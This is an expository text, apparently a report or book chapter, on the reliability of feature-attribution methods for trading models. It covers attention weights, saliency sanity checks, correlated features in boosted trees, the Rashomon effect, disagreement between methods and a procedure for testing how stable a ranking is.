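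The model produces two sets of weights as it runs, so they require no extra computation. One layer gives each feature a weight, and these weights add up to 100%. In 2015–2020, the daily return had the largest average weight, 30.8%. Another layer, called attention, gives each past day a weight based on its learned relevance, and these weights also add up to 100%.

The feature shares are a doubtful measure of importance. Wood and colleagues also trained a version of the model with four additional features that help it detect abrupt changes in the market. From January to mid-October 2020, which included the Covid crash, this version had a Sharpe ratio of 2.47 before trading costs, compared with 1.22 for the original. Yet the four features had a combined share of only 21.4%, less than the 33% they would have had if all twelve features had equal shares. The researchers suggest that the four features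 mattered more during the crash than afterwards. Another possible explanation is that each share multiplies the output of a small network that processes the feature, so a small share of a large output can have more effect than a large share of a small one. The two versions were also trained separately and compared over less than ten months, so luck may account for some of the difference in performance.

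The attention weights look more convincing. Wood and colleagues plotted them from a single training run for the FTSE 100 before the 2008 crash. Two dates in similar upward trends had almost identical patterns, and the peaks tended to fall near turning points in the market. However, the model passes its data through a component that carries a memory from one day to the next before it applies attention, so a high weight on 1 March may reflect something that happened in February. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that attention gives an incomplete picture of networks with this kind of memory.

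### Is attention an explanation?

The main dispute about attention began with models that process language. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradient-based importance across a range of language tasks and found that they were often uncorrelated. Jain and Wallace could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get equivalent predictions. If the model would have made the same prediction while attending to other words, the weights can hardly be the reason for it. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide a meaningful explanation.

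In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, the first of which replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones to see whether attention helps at all. The second retrains the model with different random seeds to measure how much the weights normally vary. The third transfers fixed attention weights to a simpler model, and the fourth trains a whole model to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They could still find alternative weights, but these performed poorly in the simpler model, which suggests that the learned weights had captured something useful. This weakens Jain and Wallace's argument but doesn't prove that attention explains a prediction.

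*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use a method designed for that purpose. This is good advice for trading firms too. Attention plots can help a developer notice that a model is using the wrong part of the data, but a validator should not accept them as the only evidence of which days drove a trade. The test with equal weights is worth running first, because if the forecasts are just as good without the learned weights, there is little reason to interpret those weights.

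### Tests on scrambled networks and noisy inputs

Before 2018, researchers often judged attributions for images by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and recalculated the attributions. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. An attribution that describes what a network has learned should change in both tests. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same pictures from random weights as from trained ones.

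Once the weights were random, the signed attributions from integrated gradients and gradient times input had almost no rank correlation with the originals. But their sizes remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the picture. Both methods multiply by the input, so large inputs tend to get large attributions even from a network that has learned nothing. In a trading model, a chart of attribution sizes may highlight the day of a market crash simply because the return was large. A reader could easily take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise crashes.

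Later work made the verdicts on individual methods less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that attributions from DeepLIFT and its SHAP version do change when the network's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and guided backpropagation passed on images designed to contain several objects. A firm should therefore run the test on its own network and data, which requires only an untrained copy of the network. If the trained and untrained networks produce similar attributions, the report gives little information about what the model has learned.

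Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the inputs instead. They added random noise, too faint for a person to notice, to 512 images that a network had classified correctly. The network kept the same labels, with similar confidence. Yet on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000, whether they were ranked by gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Noise designed to alter the explanation changed it even more, in one case shifting importance from a truck to a cloud above it.

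A gradient correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one input, and the researchers did not conclude that the methods were broken. In these networks, the sensitivity itself changed sharply between almost identical images. The researchers attribute this partly to the large number of inputs, and the effect was weaker for smaller images. The Momentum Transformer, with 2,000 inputs, is therefore more likely to have this problem than the stock-ranking model, with four. A validator can check for it by adding noise about the size of ordinary price errors and recalculating the attributions.

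### Time series with planted answers

Researchers cannot tell from real market data which inputs a network used, so they create data in which they know where the signal is. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 datasets, most of them with 50 features over 50 time steps. In a typical one, they raised certain features at certain times for one class of examples and lowered them for the other. They trained several types of network and kept those with more than 95% accuracy. A good attribution method should give most of the credit to the altered values.

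Most combinations of network and method failed to do so. They often identified the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all the features in them, including ones that contained only noise. The type of network mattered more than the attribution method. For the LSTM, a common type of network with a built-in memory, masking the inputs that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as masking inputs chosen at random. For a trading model, such a report might correctly show that Tuesday's data mattered, but not whether the return or the spread was responsible.

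Ismail and colleagues got much better results by scoring time steps and features separately. They first masked each time step to see how much the attributions changed, then masked individual features only within the important steps, and multiplied the two scores. This requires many more calculations, and it is unclear how well it would work on market data, where the signal is far weaker than in a task that a model performs with 95% accuracy.

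*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows that some newer methods designed for time series cannot tell an indirect effect from a direct one when a series depends on its own past. For example, if high volatility on Monday widens the spread on Tuesday, and the model uses only the spread, these methods could attribute the model's output to volatility as if the model used it. Firms can now test for this kind of error more easily with *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), free software that generates series with planted signals and scores attributions against them.

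### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some failures are unavoidable for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the attributions add up. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.

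The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the small range in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and differently outside it. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough. Under these conditions, for any two ways a model might behave near a given stock, there are two models that behave in those ways and have the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution has no guarantee of telling them apart better than by guessing.

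Suppose two networks both forecast 0 for a stock with no momentum and 1% for a stock with momentum of 30%. In one, the forecast is still rising at 30%. In the other, it has peaked and is falling, like the score that Kumar and colleagues described. With a baseline of zero, momentum is credited with one percentage point in both cases, so the attribution cannot show whether slightly more momentum would raise or lower the forecast. It also cannot reliably show whether the forecast responds to small changes in a feature at all, which a validator may want to know about a feature that the model is supposed to ignore.

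The theorem describes the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the methods to answer these two questions about them. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, which resemble trading data more than images do, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, though they failed in other cases. Both describe the model's behaviour near the input, which is what the questions were about.

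Changing the feature and running the model again is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to detect whether a feature matters locally. Suppose the forecast can never change faster than the feature, and the validator wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the forecast by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features that may change together takes about 20,000 trials. That is still manageable for a small network, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features.

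### Signals from text

Attribution becomes harder to interpret when a feature is itself the output of another model. *FinLLM-KG* (2026) describes a trading system in which a language model reads a news article and facts from the company's annual report, then produces a sentiment score. To explain one score of +0.790, the researchers removed different sets of sentences, had the model score the remaining text, and used Kernel SHAP to divide the credit among the sentences. They calculated exact Shapley values for the four facts from the annual report.

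For the baseline, the researchers assigned an empty article a score of zero instead of having the model score it. If the model tends to score a well-known company positively whatever the article says, this method attributes that tendency to the article's sentences.

Suppose a firm adds this sentiment score to the stock-ranking model as a fifth feature, and the report attributes 0.3 percentage points of a forecast to it. If the firm runs the language model itself, it can also show that most of the score came from a sentence about job cuts. But this doesn't explain why the language model treats job cuts as good news, which depends on billions of weights and on training text the firm has probably never seen. That text may include reports of what the share price did next, in which case the feature would perform better in a backtest than it could in live trading. If a vendor supplies only the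 score, the firm cannot identify the sentence, and an update to the vendor's model could change what the feature measures while the firm's own model stays the same.

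## Sharing credit among features that carry the same information

Twelve-month momentum and six-month momentum both contain the last six months of returns. If a stock's monthly returns are independent, the two features have a correlation of about 0.71. Each feature's importance score therefore depends partly on how the method treats the other. Analysts call this distortion the substitution effect, because one feature can stand in for another.

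### One signal, several scores

The effect is easiest to see with exact copies. Suppose a model's forecast equals a single feature with a variance of 1, and the outcome is that feature plus noise. The average squared difference between two unrelated values of the feature is twice its variance, so shuffling the feature raises the average squared error by 2.

Now the firm buys the same feature from a second vendor, and the model averages the two copies, so its forecasts do not change. But shuffling one copy disturbs the forecasts half as much as shuffling the single feature did, which adds a quarter as much squared error, or 0.5 instead of 2. The two scores add up to 1, so the pair appears half as important as the single feature. With ten copies, each would score 0.02, and the ten scores would add up to 0.2.

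Shuffling both copies together, so that each stock gets both values from the same other stock, raises the error by the full 2. If the validator shuffles the two columns separately, part of the disturbance cancels out and the error rises by only 1.5.

Other scores divide the same signal differently. The table gives each score as a percentage of what the feature would get if it had no copy:

| Score | Each copy | Both copies added up |
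|---|---|---|
| Split importance | Any share | 100% |
| Permutation importance | 25% | 50% |
| Drop-and-retrain importance | 0% | 0% |
| Single-feature importance | 100% | 200% |
| SHAP importance (interventional) | 50% | 100% |

A developer who deleted every feature with a drop-and-retrain score of zero would delete both copies and lose the signal. Split importance has no fixed division between the copies, because both offer the same split. *Null importance* (2026) uses a pair of identical features to show that their shares can depend on how the algorithm builds its trees rather than on the data.

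Real features are rarely exact copies. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out the permutation score for two normally distributed features that are equally good predictors. Each has a correlation of τ with the outcome, the two have a correlation of c with each other, and all the variables have a variance of 1:

permutation importance of each feature = 2 × (τ ÷ (1 + c))²

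Suppose two momentum features each have a correlation of 0.03 with returns and 0.71 with each other. Each then scores the same as a feature that is unrelated to the others and has a correlation of 0.03 ÷ 1.71 = 0.0175 with returns. A bid-ask spread with a correlation of 0.02 with returns would rank first, although it is a weaker predictor than either momentum feature.

This result differs from the simulations by Hooker and Mentch, in which random forests overrated related features, because the two studies hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's correlation with the outcome, so the best model gives each feature a smaller weight as the features become more alike. Hooker and Mentch fix the weights, so the inflated scores in their simulations come only from the unrealistic combinations that shuffling creates. Both effects can occur in the same trading model,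 so a validator can't correct a related feature's score with a simple formula, and may not even know whether it is too high or too low.

### Why forests spread credit and boosting concentrates it

Because a random forest grows its trees independently, two equally useful features are each chosen about half of the time. Over 300 independent choices, each feature's share will usually be within six percentage points of 50%, and more trees bring the shares closer together.

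Each boosted tree fits the errors of the trees before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever feature the algorithm happens to choose first. If the first tree splits on twelve-month momentum, it removes part of the momentum signal from the errors, which makes both momentum features less useful to the next tree. In their account, twelve-month momentum still fits the remaining errors slightly better, so later trees choose it more often, and its small lead grows over hundreds of trees.

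Caraker and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified form of boosting that fits straight lines. In their example, the outcome is feature A plus noise, and feature B has a correlation of 0.9 with A. If the first step uses A and removes a tenth of its signal, A can still reduce the squared error by 0.81, while B can reduce it by only 0.66, so the second step uses A again. But A is the only real cause here, so using it again is correct. If A and B matter equally, A's covariance with the errors falls to 90% of its original value after the first step and B's to 91%, so the second step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the two features would alternate in this case. They attribute the concentration in real models to threshold splits, trees with several levels and the random restriction of features, but they do not derive it from these, so their evidence for it is experimental.

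The researchers' most direct test, which they repeated 50 times, used five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. Equal sharing would give each feature 20% of the group's importance. As the researchers added trees to a single boosted model, the leading feature's share kept growing. When they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat.

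A larger experiment measured stability, here the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 runs. Each run generated 5,000 new cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. The researchers calculated SHAP importance in four ways:

| Basis of the explanation | Stability with no correlation | Stability at correlation 0.9 | Forecast error at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 models with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
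| Average of about 12 models with varied settings | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |
| Best of 30 tuned models, the usual practice | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |

The differences look small partly because most of the ranking was easy. The groups' weights ranged from 0 to 2, so even an unstable method would usually put the strongest groups first.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that independence between models removes most of the bias, because the two averages perform equally well despite their different designs. This is plausible, but averaging a dozen or more models would reduce any random variation, not only the advantage of the feature chosen first. The very large model is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it was the least stable even when the features were uncorrelated and it forecast much worse than the others. Correlated features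 can therefore explain only part of the gap in stability. Its stability also rose to 0.967 at a correlation of 0.5 before falling, rather than declining steadily. Another single model, with 2,000 trees, scored 0.956, almost the same as the usual practice. The test with growing numbers of trees is better evidence for the proposed mechanism.

Most of the evidence is synthetic, and none comes from markets. When the researchers added curved effects and interactions, stability at a correlation of 0.9 fell to 0.811 for the usual single model and 0.887 for the average of varied models. On real breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of measurements have correlations above 0.9, averaging raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925. On California house prices, with only eight features, stability rose from 0.969 to 0.978, which could easily be due to chance.

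Random forests were as stable as the averaged models in the main experiment, as the theory predicts. But their forecast error was much larger, at 0.957, and their five most important features varied far more from run to run. Switching from boosting to a forest just to get steadier scores could therefore do more harm than good.

### What the companion paper proves

In a second paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that if equally good models disagree about the order of two features, no feature ranking can match every model's scores, stay the same for all the models and put every pair of features in order at the same time. The proof is that if one model scores twelve-month momentum higher and another scores six-month momentum higher, any fixed order contradicts one of them. A computer check has confirmed that the proof is correct.

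The theorem is therefore of little help to a validator, who needs to know how often models disagree. The paper's results show that ranking correlated features is like a coin flip, as the abstract puts it, only if the features are also about equally important. In data on 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but retraining almost never changed their order because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 92% had at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5, and 68% had at least one such pair that changed order in more than a tenth of the retrained models.

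The paper also gives a formula predicting that when boosting divides credit between two equivalent features, the one chosen first gets 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. For the deepest trees, the ratio was 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, where the formula gives 1.1, so something other than correlation caused most of the imbalance. The computer check confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions about how often trees use each feature, but not that those assumptions hold for real trees. The researchers call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction.

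In an experiment closer to real trading, researchers generated five series in which each value depends on the one before, then calculated rolling averages and similar features from them, much as a trading firm does with prices. The least stable pair was a series and its own five-period average, which had a correlation of 0.996 and whose order in the importance ranking was close to random. However, features from the same series changed places less often on average than features from unrelated series (9% of the time compared with 14%), so correlation was not the main source of instability in this test. Many features may have changed places because their scores were similar.

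### Scoring clusters of features

López de Prado's remedy, in his Cambridge book, is to score groups of similar features instead of individual ones. A validator can do this in four steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of features.
2. Convert each correlation into a distance, such as √(1 − |correlation|). The absolute value matters because a feature and its negative carry the same information.
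3. Join the closest features into clusters.
4. Add up the split importance of each cluster's features, or shuffle them together on out-of-sample data.

Scoring clusters takes less computation than scoring every feature. With 1,000 features in 100 clusters and 100 shuffles each, the model produces 10,000 new sets of forecasts per test period instead of 100,000, with no retraining. Shuffling the momentum features together also prevents impossible price histories, though it can still pair a stock's momentum with an implausible volatility.

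The validator cannot get the same result by adding up individual permutation scores. *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data* (2014) reports experiments in which a group's score equalled the sum of its members' scores when the members were independent, but exceeded that sum when they were positively correlated. This matches the example of the two copies, where the pair scored 2 and the individual scores added up to 1.

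The correlation matrix depends on which data the validator uses. In a crisis, volatility and spreads rise for nearly all stocks at once, so the correlation between them will be higher across all months than among stocks in the same month. The stock-ranking model compares stocks within a month, so the validator should calculate correlations for each month and average them. When there are many features, unrelated ones can also correlate by chance. Among a thousand unrelated features, which form 499,500 pairs, the strongest correlation would be about 0.3 with 250 independent observations.

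Someone also has to choose the number of clusters. A common guide is the silhouette score, which compares a feature's average distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The validator can try several numbers of clusters and keep the one with the clearest separation. A simpler method is to group features whose correlation exceeds a cut-off, but choosing the cut-off takes judgement. Caraker and colleagues recommend 0.5 but used 0.3 for a dataset of German loans.

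Suppose volatility and the spread have a correlation of 0.5 in calm months and 0.8 in a crisis. With a cut-off of 0.6, the stock-ranking model's features form three clusters in calm months and two in the crisis. Momentum might then rank first in calm months, and volatility and the spread together might rank first in the crisis, even though the model is the same. The validator should therefore try several cut-offs and periods, and compare the scores only when the clusters contain the same features.

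Clusters can also differ in how strongly their features are correlated. In random forest simulations in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021), shuffling gave a loosely correlated group, on average, less than half the score of a tightly correlated one. The paper treats this gap as an artifact and warns against comparing such groups when the model was trained on individual features. A report should therefore give the typical correlation within each cluster next to its score.

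### Replacing features with principal components

Principal components are uncorrelated weighted combinations of the features. If twelve-month and six-month momentum are standardised and have a correlation of 0.71, the first component is their sum and accounts for about 85% of the total variance. The second is their difference, which accounts for the other 15% and roughly shows whether a stock's gains came early or late in the year.

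The usual procedure is to calculate the components on the training data, train a new model on them and score each component. This takes only one extra training run, but the scores describe the new model, not the one the firm trades with. The validator can avoid retraining by shuffling one component, converting the components back into the original features and running the approved model on those.

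The larger problem is that principal components are hard to interpret. With two momentum features, the components have obvious meanings, but with 1,000 features, each component may mix all 1,000. Caraker and colleagues point out that the method removes correlation but loses the features' original meaning. The weights also change when the firm recalculates them on new data. A component with little variance can still be the one that forecasts returns, so the validator should not discard small components before scoring them. Principal components are most useful within an already identified cluster of features, such as momentum.

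### Averaging over retrained models

To average attributions, the developer trains perhaps 25 models on the same data with different random seeds and checks that they forecast about equally well. The developer then calculates SHAP values for each model with the same background data and averages them. If one model takes ten minutes to train, 25 take about four hours on one machine, plus the time for the attributions. The seeds matter only if training involves random sampling. When the researchers turned off sampling of rows and features, all 50 of their boosted models gave identical rankings, which a careless validator could mistake for stability. If training involves no random sampling, the developer can instead train each model on a different random part of the data.

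It is hard to know in advance how many models are enough. Caraker and colleagues say that 25 models bring the rate at which features change places below 1%, but in another of their synthetic tests it was still 3.7%. For tumour perimeter and area, which have a correlation of 0.98 in the breast cancer data, it was about 30%. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was apparently just one average to take. Their own formula is more cautious:

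number of models needed = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference between two features' scores ÷ average difference)²

The target error rate is 5%. For perimeter and area, the average difference was about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires about 120 models.

Averaging across varied models can also give too much credit to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. The researchers simulated an outcome with one cause and a second feature that only had a correlation of 0.9 with that cause. A single model gave the second feature 6.8% of the credit, and the average of varied models gave it 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, the average gave it 17.3%.

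A more basic objection is that the average describes a group of models, while the firm trades only one. Suppose twelve-month momentum receives 90% of the momentum credit in the approved model, but an average of 50% across 25 retrained models. The average fairly describes what this kind of model tends to learn, but if a vendor sends faulty twelve-month data tomorrow, the approved model will be almost fully exposed to the error. Caraker and colleagues recognise this problem and present averaging as a way to audit the traded model's explanation, with both sets of scores in the validation file. A large gap between them is a sign that the approved model's ranking may change if the model is retrained.

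The objection does not apply if the firm trades on the average forecast of all 25 models. Shapley values are linear, so averaging the models' attributions gives exactly the attribution of the average forecast, provided the baseline is the same. The developer has to average the attributions before taking absolute values. If momentum adds 0.3 points to one model's forecast and subtracts 0.3 from another's, it has no effect on the average of the two forecasts, but averaging the absolute values would give 0.3.

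### Momentum as a group and twelve-month momentum alone

A supervisor can accept a firm's claim that its model relies mainly on momentum if the firm lists the features it counts as momentum and chose them before seeing the importance scores. The firm must also have shuffled those features together in the approved model, using out-of-sample data, and the result should hold for other reasonable groupings. The firm does not have to settle how the individual features share the credit.

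The supervisor should reject the claim that twelve-month momentum drives the strategy if equally accurate retrained models often rank six-month momentum higher. The next monthly retraining could reverse the order without any real change in the strategy. Claims about single trades need at least as much care. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications with five related income features and found that, for 43% of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models was used. But a high correlation between features is not enough on its own to reject a claim. If twelve-month momentum ranks first in nearly every retrained model, as the stronger feature did in the loan data, the firm has good evidence for singling it out.

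A firm can also make the narrower claim that the model version approved in March responds more to twelve-month momentum than to six-month momentum. It can demonstrate this by changing each input in that version and recording how the forecasts change. The supervisor can accept the result for as long as the firm uses that version.

Momentum measures over different periods can be correlated and still lead to opposite trades, so calling them interchangeable contributors, as Caraker and colleagues suggest for correlated features, goes too far. Consider a stock that fell 40% in the first half of the year and rose 20% in the second. Its six-month momentum is +20%, but its twelve-month momentum is −28%. A model that relies on the shorter measure might buy the stock, and one that relies on the longer measure might sell it short. After a crash and a rebound, many stocks have this pattern at the same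 time. An importance score for momentum as a group does not show how the firm would trade in such a market. To find out, the firm has to run the approved model on stocks like these.

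## Measuring how much a ranking changes between runs, methods and market periods

Suppose the stock-ranking model's importance report puts twelve-month momentum first in March and the bid-ask spread first in April. The market may have changed, but there are three other possible causes. The explanation software may have drawn different random samples, the April retraining may have produced a different model, or somebody may have switched methods. A validator can separate the four by changing one thing at a time:

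| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the explanation | The explanation software's random seed | Model, method and stocks |
| Retraining | The training seed, or the sample of training data | Method, explanation seed, background data and stocks |
| Choice of method | The method | Model and stocks |
| Change in the market | The period that the stocks come from | Model, method, explanation seed and background data |

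### Comparing two rankings

Suppose the model also takes in a fifth feature, company size. One run ranks the five features 1-2-3-4-5, and another gives the same features the ranks 2-1-3-5-4. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, where n is the number of features:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Four features moved by one place each, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. The correlation is high even though the top feature changed and only one feature kept its place. With so few features, 0.8 is also fairly easy to reach by chance. Five features can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of these have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so two random rankings would agree this well about 7% of the time.

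A low correlation can also be misleading when there are many features. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to tell whether medical supplies travelled by air or by land and sea, then compared SHAP rankings of 47 features over 20 retrainings. Logistic regression had the steadiest full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the steadiest top five, as measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both top fives divided by the number in either. It was 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.38 for one of the neural networks. The tree ensembles' full rankings varied more because these models gave most features almost no importance, and the order of those features was largely noise.

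Each of the 20 runs also used a new split of the data and new random samples for Kernel SHAP. The results therefore show how much the whole procedure varies, but not how much of the variation comes from retraining.

### Several explanations of one decision

Hwang and colleagues separated two of the causes by using one random seed for training and another for the explanation. To measure randomness in the explanation, they kept each trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times with different samples of 100 background cases. One neural network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. The prediction was the same every time, but the main reasons were not:

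| Feature | Range of ranks in five runs | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 2–11 | 1 |

Hwang and colleagues chose this applicant as an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same data, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Rankings were less stable in a larger set of 9,000 test borrowers. With the same type of network, the top feature changed between the five runs for 68% of them.

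The attributions themselves changed little, but many were almost equal, so a small random difference was enough to reorder the features. Savings and the checking account, for example, had median attributions of 0.055 and 0.050. A swap between them is harmless if the reader sees the numbers, but a report that gives only the ranks doesn't show how close they are.

Runs agree more often when they use more background data. In the data on 9,000 borrowers, two runs had different top threes 49% of the time with 100 background cases and 19% of the time with 1,600. Summarising the training data as 100 typical cases also made runs agree much more often. But the summary is meant to approximate the result with the full background data, and its top three differed from that result in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

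For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP with fixed background data removes this randomness. *FMMO* (2026), which describes a model-monitoring system, uses TreeSHAP so that a change in the explanation can be attributed to drift. This works only if the model also stays the same.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement between feature rankings than the explanation software did on their two smaller datasets, and less on their two larger ones. The comparison is approximate because the researchers could not fully control Kernel SHAP's internal sampling. Market data have many rows but few independent observations, so it's hard to say which pattern a trading firm should expect, and the firm should measure both sources of disagreement.

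### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Retraining can change a ranking because many different models may fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned it into a measurement. They start with a version of permutation importance that is a ratio instead of a difference:

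model reliance on a feature = average loss with the feature shuffled ÷ average loss with the true data

They then choose a reference model and consider every model of a given type whose expected loss is at most ε higher than the reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this group. If the range is narrow and well above 1, every good model of that type relies on the feature. If it includes 1, at least one good model does not rely on it.

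For market data, the range can be very wide. Suppose again that twelve-month and six-month momentum each have a correlation of 0.03 with returns and 0.71 with each other. The best linear model that uses both has an R-squared of 0.105%, while the best that uses only one has 0.09%. A firm would need about 105,000 independent observations for this gap to reach two standard errors, so it can't realistically tell these models apart by their accuracy. If ε equals the gap, shuffling twelve-month momentum could add between zero and about 0.20% of the variance of returns to the squared error, depending on which linear model the firm trained. In the most accurate model, shuffling it would add 0.06%.

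For trading models, differences in loss are easier to read than the model reliance ratio. If a model with an R-squared of 0.4% relied on a single feature for its entire forecast, its model reliance would be only about 1.008, because nearly all of the loss comes from variation the model can't predict with or without the feature.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, associate the Rashomon effect particularly with noisy tabular data, which describes stock returns well. The full range is difficult to calculate, however. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel regression but call the calculation for neural networks an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that importance measures based on a set of good models can also change when the data are resampled, so it combines the good models from many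 resampled datasets.

A simpler approach is to retrain the model many times, though this explores only some of the possible models. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on data about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The models were almost equally accurate, and their rankings were steady at the top and bottom. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and the same feature ranked last in all 100. The middle of the ranking varied more, with one feature taking 25 different ranks from 15th to 61st out of 79.

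Kendall's W, which measures agreement among many rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9775 despite these large moves. Lin and Wang also found that the rankings agreed far better than random ones would, but this is a very low standard. The steady bottom of the ranking is also less impressive than it sounds, because the models could hardly have used the feature in last place. It marked accounts that were eight months behind in one particular month, which applied to only two of the 30,000 accounts.

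Even the top-ranked feature can change from one model to another. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another, although the two models had nearly identical accuracy.

Feature rankings can differ even more between types of model than between retrained versions of one type. In the freight study, test accuracy varied by less than four percentage points among six models, but the least similar pair had only one top-five feature in common. Balfaqih and Arief also replaced each model's top five features with each feature's average value, which changed the predictions about four times as much as doing the same to five random features. This suggests that the models did rely on different features.

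### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, described how several methods can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreements. The interviewees cared most about whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought attribution values could not be compared directly across methods.

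Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network that used seven features to predict the risk scores of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. The researchers also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

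How much the methods disagree depends on the measure. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features for the defendants, so any two methods had to share at least three. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses the same data but also compares methods one feature at a time, using that feature's attributions across defendants. By this measure, most gradient-based methods agreed closely, apart from plain gradients.

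Later work has also questioned whether these differences are really disagreements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a comparison is informative only if the methods share, among other things, the same baseline and the same definition of an absent feature. A plain gradient measures the effect of a small change, while Kernel SHAP measures the difference from an average forecast, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. A difference between rankings is therefore not always an error, but readers can't interpret it if the report doesn't explain what its method measures.

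If two methods disagree, a validator should first check that both explain the same output and treat the features in the same way, for example by scoring a category as one feature rather than several. The validator should then make both methods use the same baseline and the same definition of an absent feature. If the rankings still differ, the validator should choose the method that suits the question rather than average the two.

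### A stability test

A firm could test its ranking in five steps:

1. Explain the approved model several times on the same stocks, changing only the explanation seed and the sample of background data. If the top features keep changing, use more background data or more samples before going further.
2. Retrain the model with different seeds and check that the new versions forecast about equally well. Explain them all with the same method, stocks, explanation seed and background data.
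3. Divide the training history into blocks of time, draw blocks at random with replacement, and retrain the model on each new sample. Test every version on the same later period.
4. Compare the rankings by rank correlation, by overlap among the top features, and by whether each feature pushes a given stock's forecast in the same direction.
5. Report a range of ranks for each feature and how often it was among the top features.

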